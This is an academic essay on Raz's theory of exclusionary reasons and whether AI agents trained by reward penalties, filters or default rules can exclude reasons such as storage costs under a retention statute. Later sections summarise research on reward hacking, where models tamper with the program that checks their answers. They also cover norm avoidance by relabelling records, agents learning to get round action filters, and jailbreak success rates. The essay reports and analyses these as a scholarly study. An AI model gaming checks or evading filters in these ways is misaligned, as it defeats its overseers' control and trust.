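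Emran Mian's *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* (2002) presents Raz with a dilemma: examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely difficult to find, but exclusion in any weaker sense is indistinguishable from weight. Himma's *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024) attributes to Mian and the legal philosopher Stephen Perry the view that Raz's exclusionary reasons are ultimately first-order reasons that outweigh the reasons against them.

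On one version of the criticism, a directive changes the weights of other reasons. Someone who knows that they overrate bargains might decide to count every discount at half its apparent appeal. A big enough discount would still persuade them. At a tenth, the discount would have to be bigger, and at zero, no discount would persuade them. Exclusion then looks like the zero end of a scale, which needs no separate theory. Adams accepts that exclusion can come in degrees.

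But reweighting a reason isn't the same as outweighing it. The retention statute outweighs the storage bill without reducing the bill's weight. The shopper who halves the appeal of a discount has instead adopted a policy about how far to act on that kind of reason, even though no other reason has outweighed the discount. A reason for adopting such a policy is a second-order reason in Raz's sense. Someone who explains exclusion as reweighting has therefore accepted much of Raz's structure, and the remaining dispute is about whether a reason's weight is ever reduced to zero.

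Mian thinks a directive hardly ever excludes other reasons. The illegally obtained confession looks like a counterexample, because a convincing one is no more admissible than a weak one. The teacher's fondness looks like another. It is much less clear that ordinary citizens treat ordinary statutes as excluding other reasons. Plenty of drivers who would never park in a disabled bay will go slightly over the speed limit when they are late.

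### Evidence and changed facts

Donald Regan, who also wrote about Raz's theory in 1989, held that a directive is evidence of what the subject's other reasons already require. Moore gives the example of a forecaster who tells you that it will rain. The forecast changes only what you should believe about today. Your reasons for and against picnics stay the same, since fresh air is still pleasant and getting wet is still unpleasant. Similarly, the regulator's warning about two medicines is very good evidence that they are dangerous together, but it doesn't make them so.

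This view can explain, without appealing to exclusion, why double counting is a mistake. If the patient has read the clinical trial the regulator relied on, she shouldn't treat the trial and the warning as independent evidence. The view also doesn't have to give up preemption. In a note in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011), Star proposes to explain preemptive reasons in terms of evidence, and says that they arise in questions about what to believe as well as what to do.

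The view works well for medicines but less well for the arbitrator. Suppose the homeowner finds conclusive proof, from facts the arbitrator already considered, that £5,000 was the fair price for the bathroom. The ruling is now worthless as evidence of the fair price, but the homeowner still owes £6,000. Heuer and Raz both insist on this difference between someone who knows better than you and someone with the power to settle what you must do. Regan's supporters have a reply to another apparent counterexample, traffic rules. There is no correct side of the road for the law to be evidence of, but once the law exists, it is excellent evidence of where everyone else will drive.

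The homeowner's debt needs another explanation, and David Enoch's account offers one. As Himma summarises it, what Raz calls an exclusionary reason changes the circumstances in a way that "triggers" reasons people already had. The homeowner had a reason to keep agreements before the dispute began. Because the homeowner agreed to pay whatever the arbitrator decided, that reason is now a reason to pay the £6,000 the arbitrator set. Heuer gives a similar case. If you promise a colleague a lift home, the colleague stops looking for other transport, so an ordinary concern not to leave people stranded now gives you a reason to turn up.

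Triggering is a good explanation of where the new first-order reason comes from, but to do without exclusion, one would also have to show that every reason a directive triggers is first-order. The homeowner presumably agreed to pay the arbitrator's figure *without reopening the question of the tiles*. If so, the ruling has triggered a standing reason not to act on certain other reasons, which is an exclusionary reason that dates from the agreement.

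### Choosing what to act on

Daniel Whiting objects to second-order reasons of every kind. You can choose to visit a friend in hospital, but you can't simply choose to do it out of affection and not out of guilt. Adams quotes Whiting's conclusion that "you cannot do something for a reason for a reason." Whiting assumes that a fact can be a reason for you to do something only if you could do it for that reason. If nobody can act for a reason, or refrain from acting for it, because of a further reason, there are no second-order reasons.

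Adams thinks this refutes Raz, though not a theory that leaves motives out. A defender of Raz might drop Whiting's assumption, but that would be awkward because Raz's own account of reasons includes a similar condition. Heuer notes that this account applies straightforwardly only to first-order reasons and that it treats obligations as a variation on the central case.

Directives allow a simpler reply because, as Moore points out, you can satisfy a reason not to act for some consideration by not doing the act at all. The homeowner can respect the ruling just by paying the £6,000, which anyone can choose to do, without having to get rid of a grievance about the tiles. Whiting's objection has more force against promises to act *from* a certain motive, such as the retailer's promise to grant deletion requests out of regard for privacy.

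The laws against revenge evictions also count against Whiting. If people had no control over whether they acted for a given reason, it would be unfair to penalise a landlord for evicting a tenant out of spite. Most of us think the penalty is fair, because the landlord could have noticed the spite and left the tenant alone.

### Does exclusion do any work?

Himma grants that exclusionary reasons are coherent but argues that they are "otiose", meaning that no decision ever needs them. In his view, the people in Raz's own examples can reach the same decisions by weighing ordinary reasons. Considering an investment is itself an act, and Ann has ordinary reasons not to do it while she is exhausted. Jeremy can treat the order as a weighty reason that is outweighed only in exceptional cases, such as when he must disobey to prevent a gross injustice. A parent can treat the promise about schools as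 a strong reason that only a catastrophe would outweigh.

Himma then argues that this holds generally. In his view, only moral, prudential (self-interested) and aesthetic reasons move us, and exclusion could be useful only where a moral requirement conflicts with self-interest or with another moral requirement. When two moral requirements conflict, as when honesty would hurt a friend's feelings, we weigh them. When morality conflicts with self-interest, the moral reason outweighs self-interest. For example, nobody may torture a person for ten seconds for a trillion dollars, and we can explain why without excluding the money. Himma concedes that one *could* describe this case as exclusion, but he argues that the description is optional, whereas there would be no problem to solve without a first-order reason not to torture. He concludes that if no sound reasoning ever requires exclusionary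 reasons, they probably don't exist.

A related article, *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority*, allows exclusion at most a very limited role. It argues that outweighing and disabling (where one fact stops another from being a reason) can explain most of what exclusion is meant to explain, and that they preserve a better connection between what there is most reason to do and what we praise people for doing.

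Part of Himma's evidence is that ordinary people have never heard of exclusionary reasons. This is weak evidence, because people can act on exclusionary reasons without knowing the term, just as they used the subjunctive for centuries before anyone named it. Himma is also confident that experiments would support him, but he doesn't cite any.

A bigger problem is that his cases have obvious answers. He assumes that people weigh reasons roughly correctly, but Raz's argument for deference was about people who don't, such as the patient choosing medicines. One can describe her complete deference to the regulator as a very heavy first-order weight, but if the weight is so heavy that her own opinion never makes a difference, the disagreement is mostly about words.

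Heuer says that exclusion also makes people predictable to each other. If you promise to meet me, I don't need to know how tired you will be or what your neighbours are cooking, because your promise excludes those things as reasons not to come. If you only had a strong reason to come, I would have some assurance, but I would have to guess at your reasons not to. Heuer's bus driver shouldn't stop outside a passenger's house, however convenient that would be for the passenger, and this predictability makes the driver useful to everyone else on the route.

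Noam Gur does not object to the concept either, but he thinks it is unreasonable to exclude valid reasons *completely*. He would replace complete exclusion with a strong disposition to comply with the law, which sufficiently serious reasons can overcome. Adams discusses a puzzle of Gur's about military orders. Soldiers must normally obey even if they think a mission puts too many civilians at risk, so the order seems to exclude civilian deaths as a reason to disobey. But if the order is to massacre civilians, their deaths are the reason the soldier should refuse. The puzzle is how the same reason can be both excluded and decisive.

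A follower of Raz would say that a massacre falls outside the order's scope. Adams instead says that the soldier faces the choice under two descriptions, "obeying an order" and "committing an atrocity", and that the excluded reason prevails when it outweighs acting as a good soldier on this occasion. Armies train soldiers to recognize when obeying an order would mean committing an atrocity.

Adams insists that this doesn't mean the soldier is weighing civilian deaths all along. That may be true of the soldier's conscious thinking, but something has to alert the soldier that this order is different, and the number of people about to die is an obvious candidate. If every increase in expected deaths makes refusal a little more likely, Gur's description is better. If the soldier ignores the number until the order falls into a recognisable category, such as deliberately shooting prisoners, Raz's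 description is better. Soldiers probably do some of each. Gur's proposal also has a weakness, because a disposition that serious reasons can overcome also gives way to reasons that only *seem* serious, and people under pressure easily find such reasons.

### Necessity and unclear rules

Raz thought that law claims authority. Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, argues that law can do this without claiming to preempt people's own reasons, even if authority gives people preemptive reasons. If I claim that a glass contains water, I haven't claimed that it contains hydrogen and oxygen, even though water consists of them. Similarly, a government that claims a right to direct people's conduct may have no view about their reasoning.

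Ehrenberg's main evidence is the defence of necessity. Under the Illinois statute he quotes, someone who commits what would otherwise be an offence is justified if they weren't to blame for the situation and reasonably believed they had to act to prevent a greater injury. For example, you may take a fire extinguisher from the shop next door to help someone trapped in a burning building. Raz answered that such defences are exceptions the law itself defines. Ehrenberg replies that courts sometimes accept a kind of necessity that no court has accepted before. In those cases, nobody had defined the exception when the defendant acted, so the defendant had to compare the evils personally, and the court approved.

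Ehrenberg also discusses a 1979 Vermont case in which protesters who had trespassed at a nuclear power plant pleaded necessity. Justice Hill thought the court shouldn't consider the plea, because the legislature had already weighed the dangers of nuclear power against its benefits. The majority considered the plea and rejected it. Ehrenberg thinks that by considering it, the majority accepted that a citizen might reasonably act on considerations the legislature had dismissed.

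Hill's opinion is very close to Raz's theory, so the case could equally serve as evidence that some judges do think of statutes as preemptive. But Raz said that the claim to preemptive force belongs to the nature of law, so one legal system without it would refute him. His best defence is that a necessity rule marks the limit of a statute's scope. Ehrenberg objects that citizens would then have to work out which reasons the legislature was supposed to have considered, which would bring back much of the work that authority was meant to save. The objection seems overstated, because most people can recognise an emergency such as a burning building without going back over the law of theft.

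Ehrenberg's other argument concerns gaps in the law. A sign says "no vehicles in the park", and someone arrives on a Segway. If no official has decided whether a Segway is a vehicle, then on Raz's own view the law may have no answer yet, and the rider has to think about what the rule is for. Ehrenberg takes this to mean reweighing the reasons the legislature weighed, but the rider can ask whether the rule is meant to protect pedestrians from fast machines without asking whether protecting them is worth the inconvenience.

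Even if Ehrenberg is right on every point, people can still treat directives as exclusionary reasons. He thinks Raz described very well how people who accept an authority let its directives preempt their reasons for acting otherwise. He denies only that the law requires them to do so.

### What the critics imply for a machine

The argument about reweighting has the clearest consequence for AI, which is that a machine that can only weigh reasons may still be able to exclude some of them. Suppose an agent decides everything by adding up weighted reasons. Whenever it judges that the retention statute applies, it gives zero weight to storage costs and every other reason within the statute's scope. Storage costs then can't affect its decision, however high they are. A second agent that left those reasons out of the sum would make the same choice in every case. Both agents exclude these reasons,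 because the reasons have no influence on either agent while the directive holds.

The equivalence holds only if the weight is exactly zero. If the agent multiplies storage costs by a thousandth instead, a bill a thousand times larger has the same effect as before. The size of the bill also must not affect the agent's judgment about whether the statute applies. If an agent starts to doubt whether old orders are really "order records" once deleting them becomes very profitable, the excluded reason is still influencing its decision.

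Whiting's objection that people may be unable to choose what moves them is less of an obstacle for an AI agent, which doesn't need to choose if its training has already fixed what influences it. But such an agent might exclude storage costs without having any reason of its own to do so. Whiting could therefore accept that such an agent is possible and still deny that there are second-order reasons.

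The theories of Regan and Enoch make obedience depend on what else the agent knows and cares about. If a statute is only evidence, an agent should rely on it less as its own knowledge improves, and a very capable agent might decide that it understands record-keeping better than the legislature did. If a statute only triggers reasons the agent already has, it will give an AI henchman little reason to comply beyond sparing its principal a fine. A developer who wanted more would have to give the agent a standing commitment to comply with valid laws.

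Moore, Gur and Himma would see no defect in an agent that gave the law great but finite weight. Gur would probably prefer such an agent, since it could refuse to take part in a massacre that its instructions did not mention. But their arguments mostly assume an agent with a sound sense of what matters and honest information. An AI agent may get most of its information from people who want something from it, and anyone who can invent a large enough emergency can outweigh the law in its reasoning.

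Ehrenberg's necessity cases illustrate the opposite risk. An agent that excluded every reason for taking someone else's property would refuse to take a fire extinguisher from a shop even to put out a fire. It would be stricter about theft than Illinois criminal law, which allows a necessity defense.

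## The view that a trained model can only weigh rules

Whether an AI agent ought to exclude reasons matters little if nobody can build one that does. A sceptic can argue that developers have only two ways to make an agent keep a rule. They can train the model to avoid breaking the rule, in which case the model weighs it against other considerations. Or they can put a filter around the model to stop illegal actions, in which case the model decides as if the rule did not exist. On this view, neither method makes the model follow the rule because the law has settled the matter.

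### The price of a violation

The case for the first claim comes from reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by scores. Engineers call the score a reward, and they call what the model learns a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each situation. The simplest way to teach a policy a rule is to subtract a penalty for each violation. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the reward becomes

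*r* − *λc*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *c* is the cost of the action (here 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't), and *λ* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose the weights in the database case are amounts of reward. Apart from the statute, they favour deletion by 9 to 1, so illegal deletion gains the agent 8. With a penalty of 10, the best policy, meaning the one that earns the most reward, keeps the records. If the storage bill rises by 3, the gain is 11 and the best policy deletes them. In general, the best policy breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty *λ*, as if the statute were a first-order reason with a weight of *λ*.

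The expected penalty also falls with the chance of detection. If the scorer detects only one violation in ten, a penalty of 10 averages 1 per violation, and the best policy, like Holmes's bad man, breaks the rule for any gain above 1.

An obvious response is to make the penalty for breaking a rule very large. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough finite penalty keeps the best policy within its limits, and that the size needed depends on how much reward is at stake. In one of its results, the penalty that guarantees the agent will rarely exceed its limit is inversely proportional to the permitted probability of exceeding it, so reducing that probability from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies the penalty by ten. The result holds for any permitted probability above zero, but not for zero. A sceptic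 can accept all of this, because a model that weighs a very large penalty against reward is still weighing the rule.

Choosing the penalty is difficult, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, so engineers often set a limit on the average number of violations instead. They call such a limit a constraint, but unlike a missing permission it leaves the illegal action available. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, *R*, whose expected number of violations, *C*, is no more than a limit *d*. This looks more like a rule and less like a price. But the usual method of solving the problem is to look for the policy that maximises

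*R* − *λ*(*C* − *d*)

where *λ* is now a number called a Lagrange multiplier. Since *λd* is the same for every policy, this amounts to maximising the reward minus *λ* for each violation, which is the penalised reward again. Under certain mathematical conditions, the right *λ* gives the solution to the original problem. Kushwaha and colleagues say that one can read the multiplier as the "price" of violating the constraint.

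Suppose the database agent may make an average of two illegal deletions a month, and its four most profitable opportunities each month are worth 20, 15, 12 and 9. The best policy makes the deletions worth 20 and 15. A penalty between 12 and 15 per deletion would produce the same conduct, so the limit in effect sets a penalty for breaking the statute, though nobody chose one. If the limit were two and a half, the best policy would also make the deletion worth 12 half of the time, and the equivalent penalty would be exactly 12. If the limit were zero, the equivalent penalty would have to be at least 20, and higher if a more profitable opportunity might turn up later. In open-ended work, nobody knows how profitable the best opportunity will be.

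Developers usually find the multiplier during training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a method in which the policy adjusts quickly to the current penalty, while the penalty rises slowly until the policy meets the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues give an update rule that also lowers the penalty when violations fall below the limit, so an agent with a good record faces a smaller penalty for breaking the law. Most people who respect a law don't think their past obedience makes it more acceptable to break it.

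Penalties can also teach an agent to evade a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) studies this "norm avoidance" in agents trained on signals of whether they have complied. The database agent, for example, might relabel old orders as drafts so that the statute no longer covers them. One remedy the paper considers is to track whether outside events or the agent's own actions stopped a norm from applying. Duties that arise only after a breach, such as a duty to notify customers whose records the firm has unlawfully deleted, are a further problem. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) suggests grading the penalties by how much of a set of norms the agent violates. A sceptic would say that the agent is still weighing those penalties against what it gains from a violation.

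### Blocking the action

Some rules must hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues describe these as hard to learn and say that engineers often enforce them from outside the policy. For instance, exceeding the motors' maximum torque even once may permanently damage a robot arm, so a safety layer adjusts the policy's torque command to keep it within the limit.

A similar filter could drop any of the database agent's commands that would delete order records. The agent would still have decided to delete the records, and its attempts might appear in the log every night. If someone removed the filter, the records would disappear. Ann, by contrast, could have signed the investment papers at any time before midnight.

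A filter may also affect what the agent learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common learning algorithms do in the long run when a supervisor changes an agent's actions. Some algorithms ignore the changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward. An agent that tries to avoid them might learn to overwrite old records instead. Developers can prevent this by choosing an algorithm that ignores the changes, but the resulting agent has no more respect for the statute than one that works around its filter.

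### Complying and following

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, asks whether lethal autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war and not just comply with them. Schieman uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's test for following a rule. The agent must accept the rule and act in conformity with it, and its acceptance must explain the action and make it rational.

Suppose engineers train a weapon on a huge record of lawful attacks without giving it any representation of the law. Schieman thinks the weapon would at best learn something resembling the ban on targeting civilians. It might learn not to target civilians *other things being equal*, but the law forbids intentionally targeting them in any circumstances. Nobody can tell from the trained network which rule it learned, so nobody could be confident it was the right one. Schieman also doubts that such a system would cope with situations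 unlike those in its training.

The distinction matters for Raz because a rule that holds only when other things are equal leaves the agent to decide whether they are. But Schieman's example is a machine with no explicit representation of the law, whereas a language model can read the retention statute, quote it and apply it to a kind of order it has never seen. That leaves Boghossian's requirement that accepting the rule must explain the action, since an agent that quotes a statute correctly may still be acting on something else.

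Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that this training gives a model shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt. When two dispositions conflict, he argues, the model often acts on whichever one the wording activates more strongly. Suppose a customer tells a database agent that she will lose her home unless it deletes her old orders tonight, which a statute forbids. If the agent deletes them, it may have done so because her message activated its disposition to help more strongly, not because it judged that her home matters more than the statute.

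Millière cites research suggesting that this training mainly changes the first few words of a model's response to a sensitive prompt, and that a little further training can bring the harmful behaviour back. Millière also tested DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some cases R1's reasoning included a safety concern, but the model produced the harmful material anyway. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds, gave better results. Still, 28 percent of attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded when testers used the most effective techniques. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

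People also fall for this kind of manipulation, as Millière acknowledges, but they resist it better when they stop to deliberate. Millière wants models that can reliably detect a conflict between norms, assess how relevant and strong each norm is in context, resolve the conflict by explicit weighing, and act on the result. Much of this list describes an agent that weighs reasons competently. If Millière is right that models lack these abilities, the claim that models can only weigh rules overstates what they can do, since an agent that responds to the most vivid phrase in a message is not comparing the strength of reasons.

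Raz's theory also suggests a different remedy. A bank clerk told never to reveal a password over the telephone is probably safer refusing every caller than assessing how sad each caller's story is. Deliberation is still useful for deciding whether the instruction applies.

### Reasons without a point of view

Some philosophers would say that nothing a language model does counts as acting for a reason. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery 2026) collects several arguments of this kind. The essay is about whether AI can make law, but the arguments apply equally to obeying it.

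In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rulebook, the person produces replies that pass for a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that computers, too, manipulate symbols without understanding them. If he is right, the database agent can produce the sentence "The statute requires me to keep these records" without grasping that anything is required of it.

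Another argument, which Avery takes mainly from the legal scholar Joshua Davis, is that moral judgment requires a first-person standpoint. Someone with that standpoint can own their reasons, which includes endorsing them and answering for them when others object. In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) expects that computers may become very good at describing the law and predicting how others will interpret it. But someone who looks to the law for moral guidance has to make moral judgments, and Davis thinks this may preserve a special role for human beings. Accepting a directive as binding, in Raz's sense, seems to be part of using the law for guidance, since a lawyer could predict every ruling of a foreign court without accepting its authority.

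Avery also cites Daniel Dennett's opposing suggestion that consciousness may be an illusion produced by the way the brain processes information. If human consciousness is an illusion, a machine's lack of it may be less of a disqualification. Avery replies that people at least treat reasons as their own and accept blame, whereas AI systems have not so far claimed to. This reply is weak because what a model claims depends heavily on what its developers trained it to say.

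Even if these arguments are right, they don't support the view that a model can only *weigh* rules, because an entity that has no reasons can't weigh them either. If storage costs affect the agent only as heat affects a thermostat, saying that the agent weighs the costs is as misleading as saying that it excludes them. Whether or not the agent has a point of view, a retailer can still ask, and needs to know, whether storage costs influence what the agent does once the statute applies.

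### From the reward to the policy

The sceptic is mathematically correct about which policy earns the most reward. But a reward describes how training selected a policy, and does not determine what the policy computes when it makes a decision.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people often mistake the reward for the trained agent's goal. In the kind of training Turner discusses, a reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin may develop habits of recognising trash and picking it up, without coming to value the reward. Training also equally favours agents that pursue anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks the goal. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for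 passing on genes but did not produce creatures that care only about doing so.

The same reasoning applies to a penalty. Suppose the agent's training contains thousands of requests to delete order records, the gain from illegal deletion is never more than 8, and the penalty is 10. One policy gives the statute a weight of 10. Another gives it a weight of 1,000. A third checks whether the statute applies and, if it does, ignores every reason within its scope. All three policies keep every record and earn the same reward, so the reward cannot have favoured the one with a weight of 10. Only that policy would delete a record illegally for a gain of 11, but the training included no such case.

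If the training did include gains above 10, the reward would favour a policy that gives way, and the sceptic would have a much better case. Even then, the training might not find the best policy. Turner notes that some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find it, but argues that the conditions for this guarantee don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

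None of this shows that a trained model *does* exclude reasons. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris use the behaviour that a pattern of thinking produces to estimate how strongly training favours that pattern. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists very different patterns that would motivate the same behaviour. By the same reasoning, the database agent might keep the records because of something other than respect for the statute, such as a desire for a high score, a desire for influence after its release for some purpose of its own, or a collection of habits that happened to score well.

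Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, also show that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to write an arithmetic expression and could cheat by tampering with the program that checked it. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt during training, and two models learned to cheat almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared, even though the training had rewarded it.

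*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models which learned to cheat also began to misbehave on other tests. Models whose training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable misbehaved much less, scoring close to models that never learned to cheat. The researchers also used synthetic documents to try to teach models that such cheating was compatible with good behaviour. These models expressed the belief when questioned and kept to it in debate, but it did not reduce their misbehaviour the way the prompts had. A model's statements about a rule are therefore weak evidence of how the rule affects its conduct.

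*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts protect only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that some of their effect may come from using any fixed prompt during training. But even a partial effect means that two models rewarded for the same conduct can develop different dispositions.

Engineers call a network's adjustable values "weights", but a weight in this sense is a number that multiplies a signal inside the network. It doesn't measure how much some consideration matters, so the name is no evidence that a trained model can only weigh rules. A system that works entirely by arithmetic can still disregard a consideration. For example, exempt income makes no difference to the bill that a tax spreadsheet calculates.

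The dilemma also does not cover laws that an agent first reads while working. The developers may never have scored a decision about order records or built a filter to protect them. Then no one has set a penalty for breaking the retention statute, and the statute's effect on the agent's decisions depends on how the agent treats rules it reads. Someone could test this by giving the agent the statute, raising the storage bill and seeing whether it starts deleting records.

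## The view that a model can exclude reasons from its decisions

An AI agent that keeps order records as a statute requires, however high the storage bill rises, already does part of what Raz described. On a functional view, treating a directive as an exclusionary reason just means having certain dispositions, which training can produce. Whether the statute gives the agent such a reason is a separate question that depends on whether the law has authority over the agent.

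### Intentions as dispositions

O'Keefe and colleagues defend a functional view of intention because their proposal depends on it. Most legal duties refer to a mental state. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, people are generally guilty of an offence only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. AI agents without mental states could hardly break such laws, so requiring them to obey would make little sense.

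O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many of the mental states the law refers to are plausibly functional, meaning that a state counts as an intention, for example, because of what it does. On this account, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to further some end and to avoid actions that would frustrate it. Developers arguably try to instil such dispositions when they train a model on human feedback. Someone can accept that a language model has these dispositions while doubting that it feels anything.

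The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose 1987 book on intention O'Keefe and colleagues cite, thought that an intention also settles a question. Someone who has decided to take the 8:15 train doesn't reopen the matter whenever she thinks of an advantage of driving, but moves on to deciding when to leave the house. If a machine can have such intentions, it can already keep some considerations from reopening a decision, which is close to excluding them. The main difference is that the traveller closed the question herself, whereas in Raz's cases somebody else's directive closes it.

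O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest, on pragmatic grounds, that policymakers can ask which way of attributing mental states to AI would best protect life, liberty and the rule of law, whatever the truth about machine minds. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations despite philosophical objections, and they might likewise presume that an agent knows any information it received while working. This could be good legal policy, but it doesn't help the retailer, because treating the agent as if it excluded storage costs won't stop it from deleting the records. The case that a model can exclude reasons has to rest on the agent's actual dispositions.

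*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that helps describe those dispositions. A system "tracks" a reason if its behaviour would be different were the reason different. A system can track some reasons and not others. For example, a self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly in response to the traffic but ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. That failure is a defect, but a designer may also want a system not to track a certain reason. An agent that excludes storage costs would make the same decision about deletion however high or low those costs were, and it would do so because of the statute.

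### Four tests

The first requirement is that the agent respond to the directive's source, not its merits. If the legislature had chosen five years, the agent should keep the records for five. If the same sentence about six years appears in a storage company's brochure, the agent should treat it as advertising. An agent that keeps the records because it has judged six years to be a sensible period complies with the statute but doesn't treat it as an authority.

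Reasons within the directive's scope must also have no effect on the decision, however strong they are. No experiment can fully confirm this, since the next increase in the bill might change the decision. But a long series of increases with no effect would be good evidence, especially if such increases readily changed the agent's decision when no statute applied.

Reasons outside the scope of the exclusion should still count. If a stalker has broken into the database and is searching it for a customer's new address, and the statute does not exclude danger to life as a reason, the agent should be able to delete her record. The storage bill should also still influence other decisions, such as whether to compress the old records or move them to a cheaper provider, because an agent that has stopped caring about costs altogether hasn't excluded them in Raz's sense.

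Finally, the exclusion should lapse when the directive lacks authority. If the legislature repeals the statute, or if the statute turns out to be a forgery, the storage bill should count again in full. Raz's account also requires the exclusion to lapse when a legally valid statute lacks legitimate authority over the agent. Legitimacy is much harder to check than validity, because people disagree about when a statute lacks it. Many developers would probably be content with an agent that checked validity and left others to judge legitimacy.

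A computer with no delete command and an agent that learned never to delete anything both pass the test about strength and fail the others.

O'Keefe and colleagues list several kinds of evidence about an AI agent's mental states, including its instructions, its written reasoning and research into its inner workings. They suggest that this research might eventually show whether a model regarded a consequence it foresaw as a reason for acting. That would help test for exclusion, because a researcher could check whether the size of the storage bill influenced the decision without trying every possible bill.

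### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty set out a formal model of reasons, based on default rules, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default rule leads from a fact to a provisional conclusion. For example, "If it is a bird, conclude that it flies" is a good default even though penguins don't fly. In Horty's model, a fact is a reason for an action when it triggers a default that recommends the action.

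If two triggered defaults conflict and one has higher priority, it defeats the other, much as a stronger reason outweighs a weaker one. Horty represents exclusion differently, with a default whose conclusion is that another default is excluded from consideration. The excluded default then has no effect, even if the fact that would trigger it is true, without any comparison of priorities.

Four defaults are enough for the database case:

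- Cost: if storage is expensive, delete the records.
- Retention: if a valid statute requires it, keep the records.
- Exclusion: if a valid statute requires keeping the records, take Cost out of play.
- Danger: if a record puts a customer's life at risk, delete that record.

Suppose the storage bill is so large that Cost has priority over Retention, and no customer is in danger. Without Exclusion, the bill triggers Cost, the statute triggers Retention, and the agent deletes the records because Cost has priority.

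The example now includes Exclusion. In Horty's model, an acceptable outcome is a self-supporting set of defaults. Roughly, the set must contain every default that the facts and its own conclusions trigger, except those that it removes from consideration or that lose to a conflicting default. A set containing only Cost fails because the statute triggers Exclusion and no default opposes it. Adding Exclusion to that set doesn't help, because Exclusion removes Cost from consideration. The only acceptable set contains Retention and Exclusion, so the agent keeps the records. A higher bill could raise Cost's priority without changing this result.

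If the stalker breaks in, the facts also trigger Danger, which Exclusion does not cover. If Danger has priority over Retention, the agent deletes the customer's record but still ignores the storage bill and keeps everybody else's records. If the legislature repeals the statute, nothing triggers Retention or Exclusion, and Cost decides the matter again. Both rules apply only while the statute is valid, whether or not it is wise.

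The example therefore passes all four tests, at least if validity is accepted as a substitute for authority. A competent programmer could implement it in an afternoon, but it is only weak evidence about a language model, because a language model has no list of defaults that anyone can inspect.

Horty's model also differs from Raz's theory in how it treats excluded reasons. Raz thought that they keep their force, but in Horty's model, once Cost is excluded, the bill is not a reason to delete the records at all. This is closer to what Moore calls the justificatory sense of exclusion. An observer who sees only the agent's conduct could not tell Horty's version of exclusion from Raz's.

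### Strict priority

A developer could instead rank considerations so that lawfulness always comes first. The agent would compare its options by the number of laws they break, and consider anything else only when options tie. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Unlike a finite penalty for breaking the law, this priority can't be outweighed by other considerations. Deleting the records breaks one law and keeping them breaks none, so the agent would keep them however much storage costs.

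If a model ranks compliance with the law strictly above every other consideration, no competing reason can change its decision, even one outside the statute's scope. The designer can soften this by counting an act as a violation only if the law offers no defence, such as necessity. Legal defences would then let some out-of-scope reasons count, though they may not cover every reason the statute was never meant to exclude.

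Uncertainty causes more trouble. Suppose keeping the records has a 1.1 percent chance of breaching a privacy law and deleting them has a 1.0 percent chance of breaching the retention statute. An agent that always minimises the chance of a violation will delete them because that risk is 0.1 percentage points lower, whatever else is at stake. It would also spend much of its time on tiny legal risks. A sensible designer would tell it to ignore small differences, but then the cost of storage would determine its choice whenever the risks were that close.

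Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, propose a more selective approach. They consider three ways a law might affect a choice: it might change what someone prefers, what they believe they are likely to get, or the context, which determines which of their existing preferences apply. For example, someone may prefer ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. They adopt the third option and simulate a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car can cross a solid line to let the vehicle pass, or stay in its lane until the line becomes dashed. The car stores a separate ranking of outcomes for each legal context.

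This can work like exclusion. If the ranking for "keep your lane" leaves out saving time, then saving time has no influence until the context changes. But the car has to infer the context from cues such as road markings and the behaviour of other drivers, so it might mistake a local habit for a law, which would fail the test about source. And if the car is only 90 percent sure of the context and averages the two rankings, saving time still affects the decision, with a tenth of its usual weight.

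### Filters on actions

A filter that blocks unlawful commands removes an option but does not change the agent's reasons for choosing it, so the agent may look for a way around the filter. The filter also stops the agent from deleting the threatened customer's record, and it keeps blocking deletions after the legislature repeals the statute, until somebody updates it.

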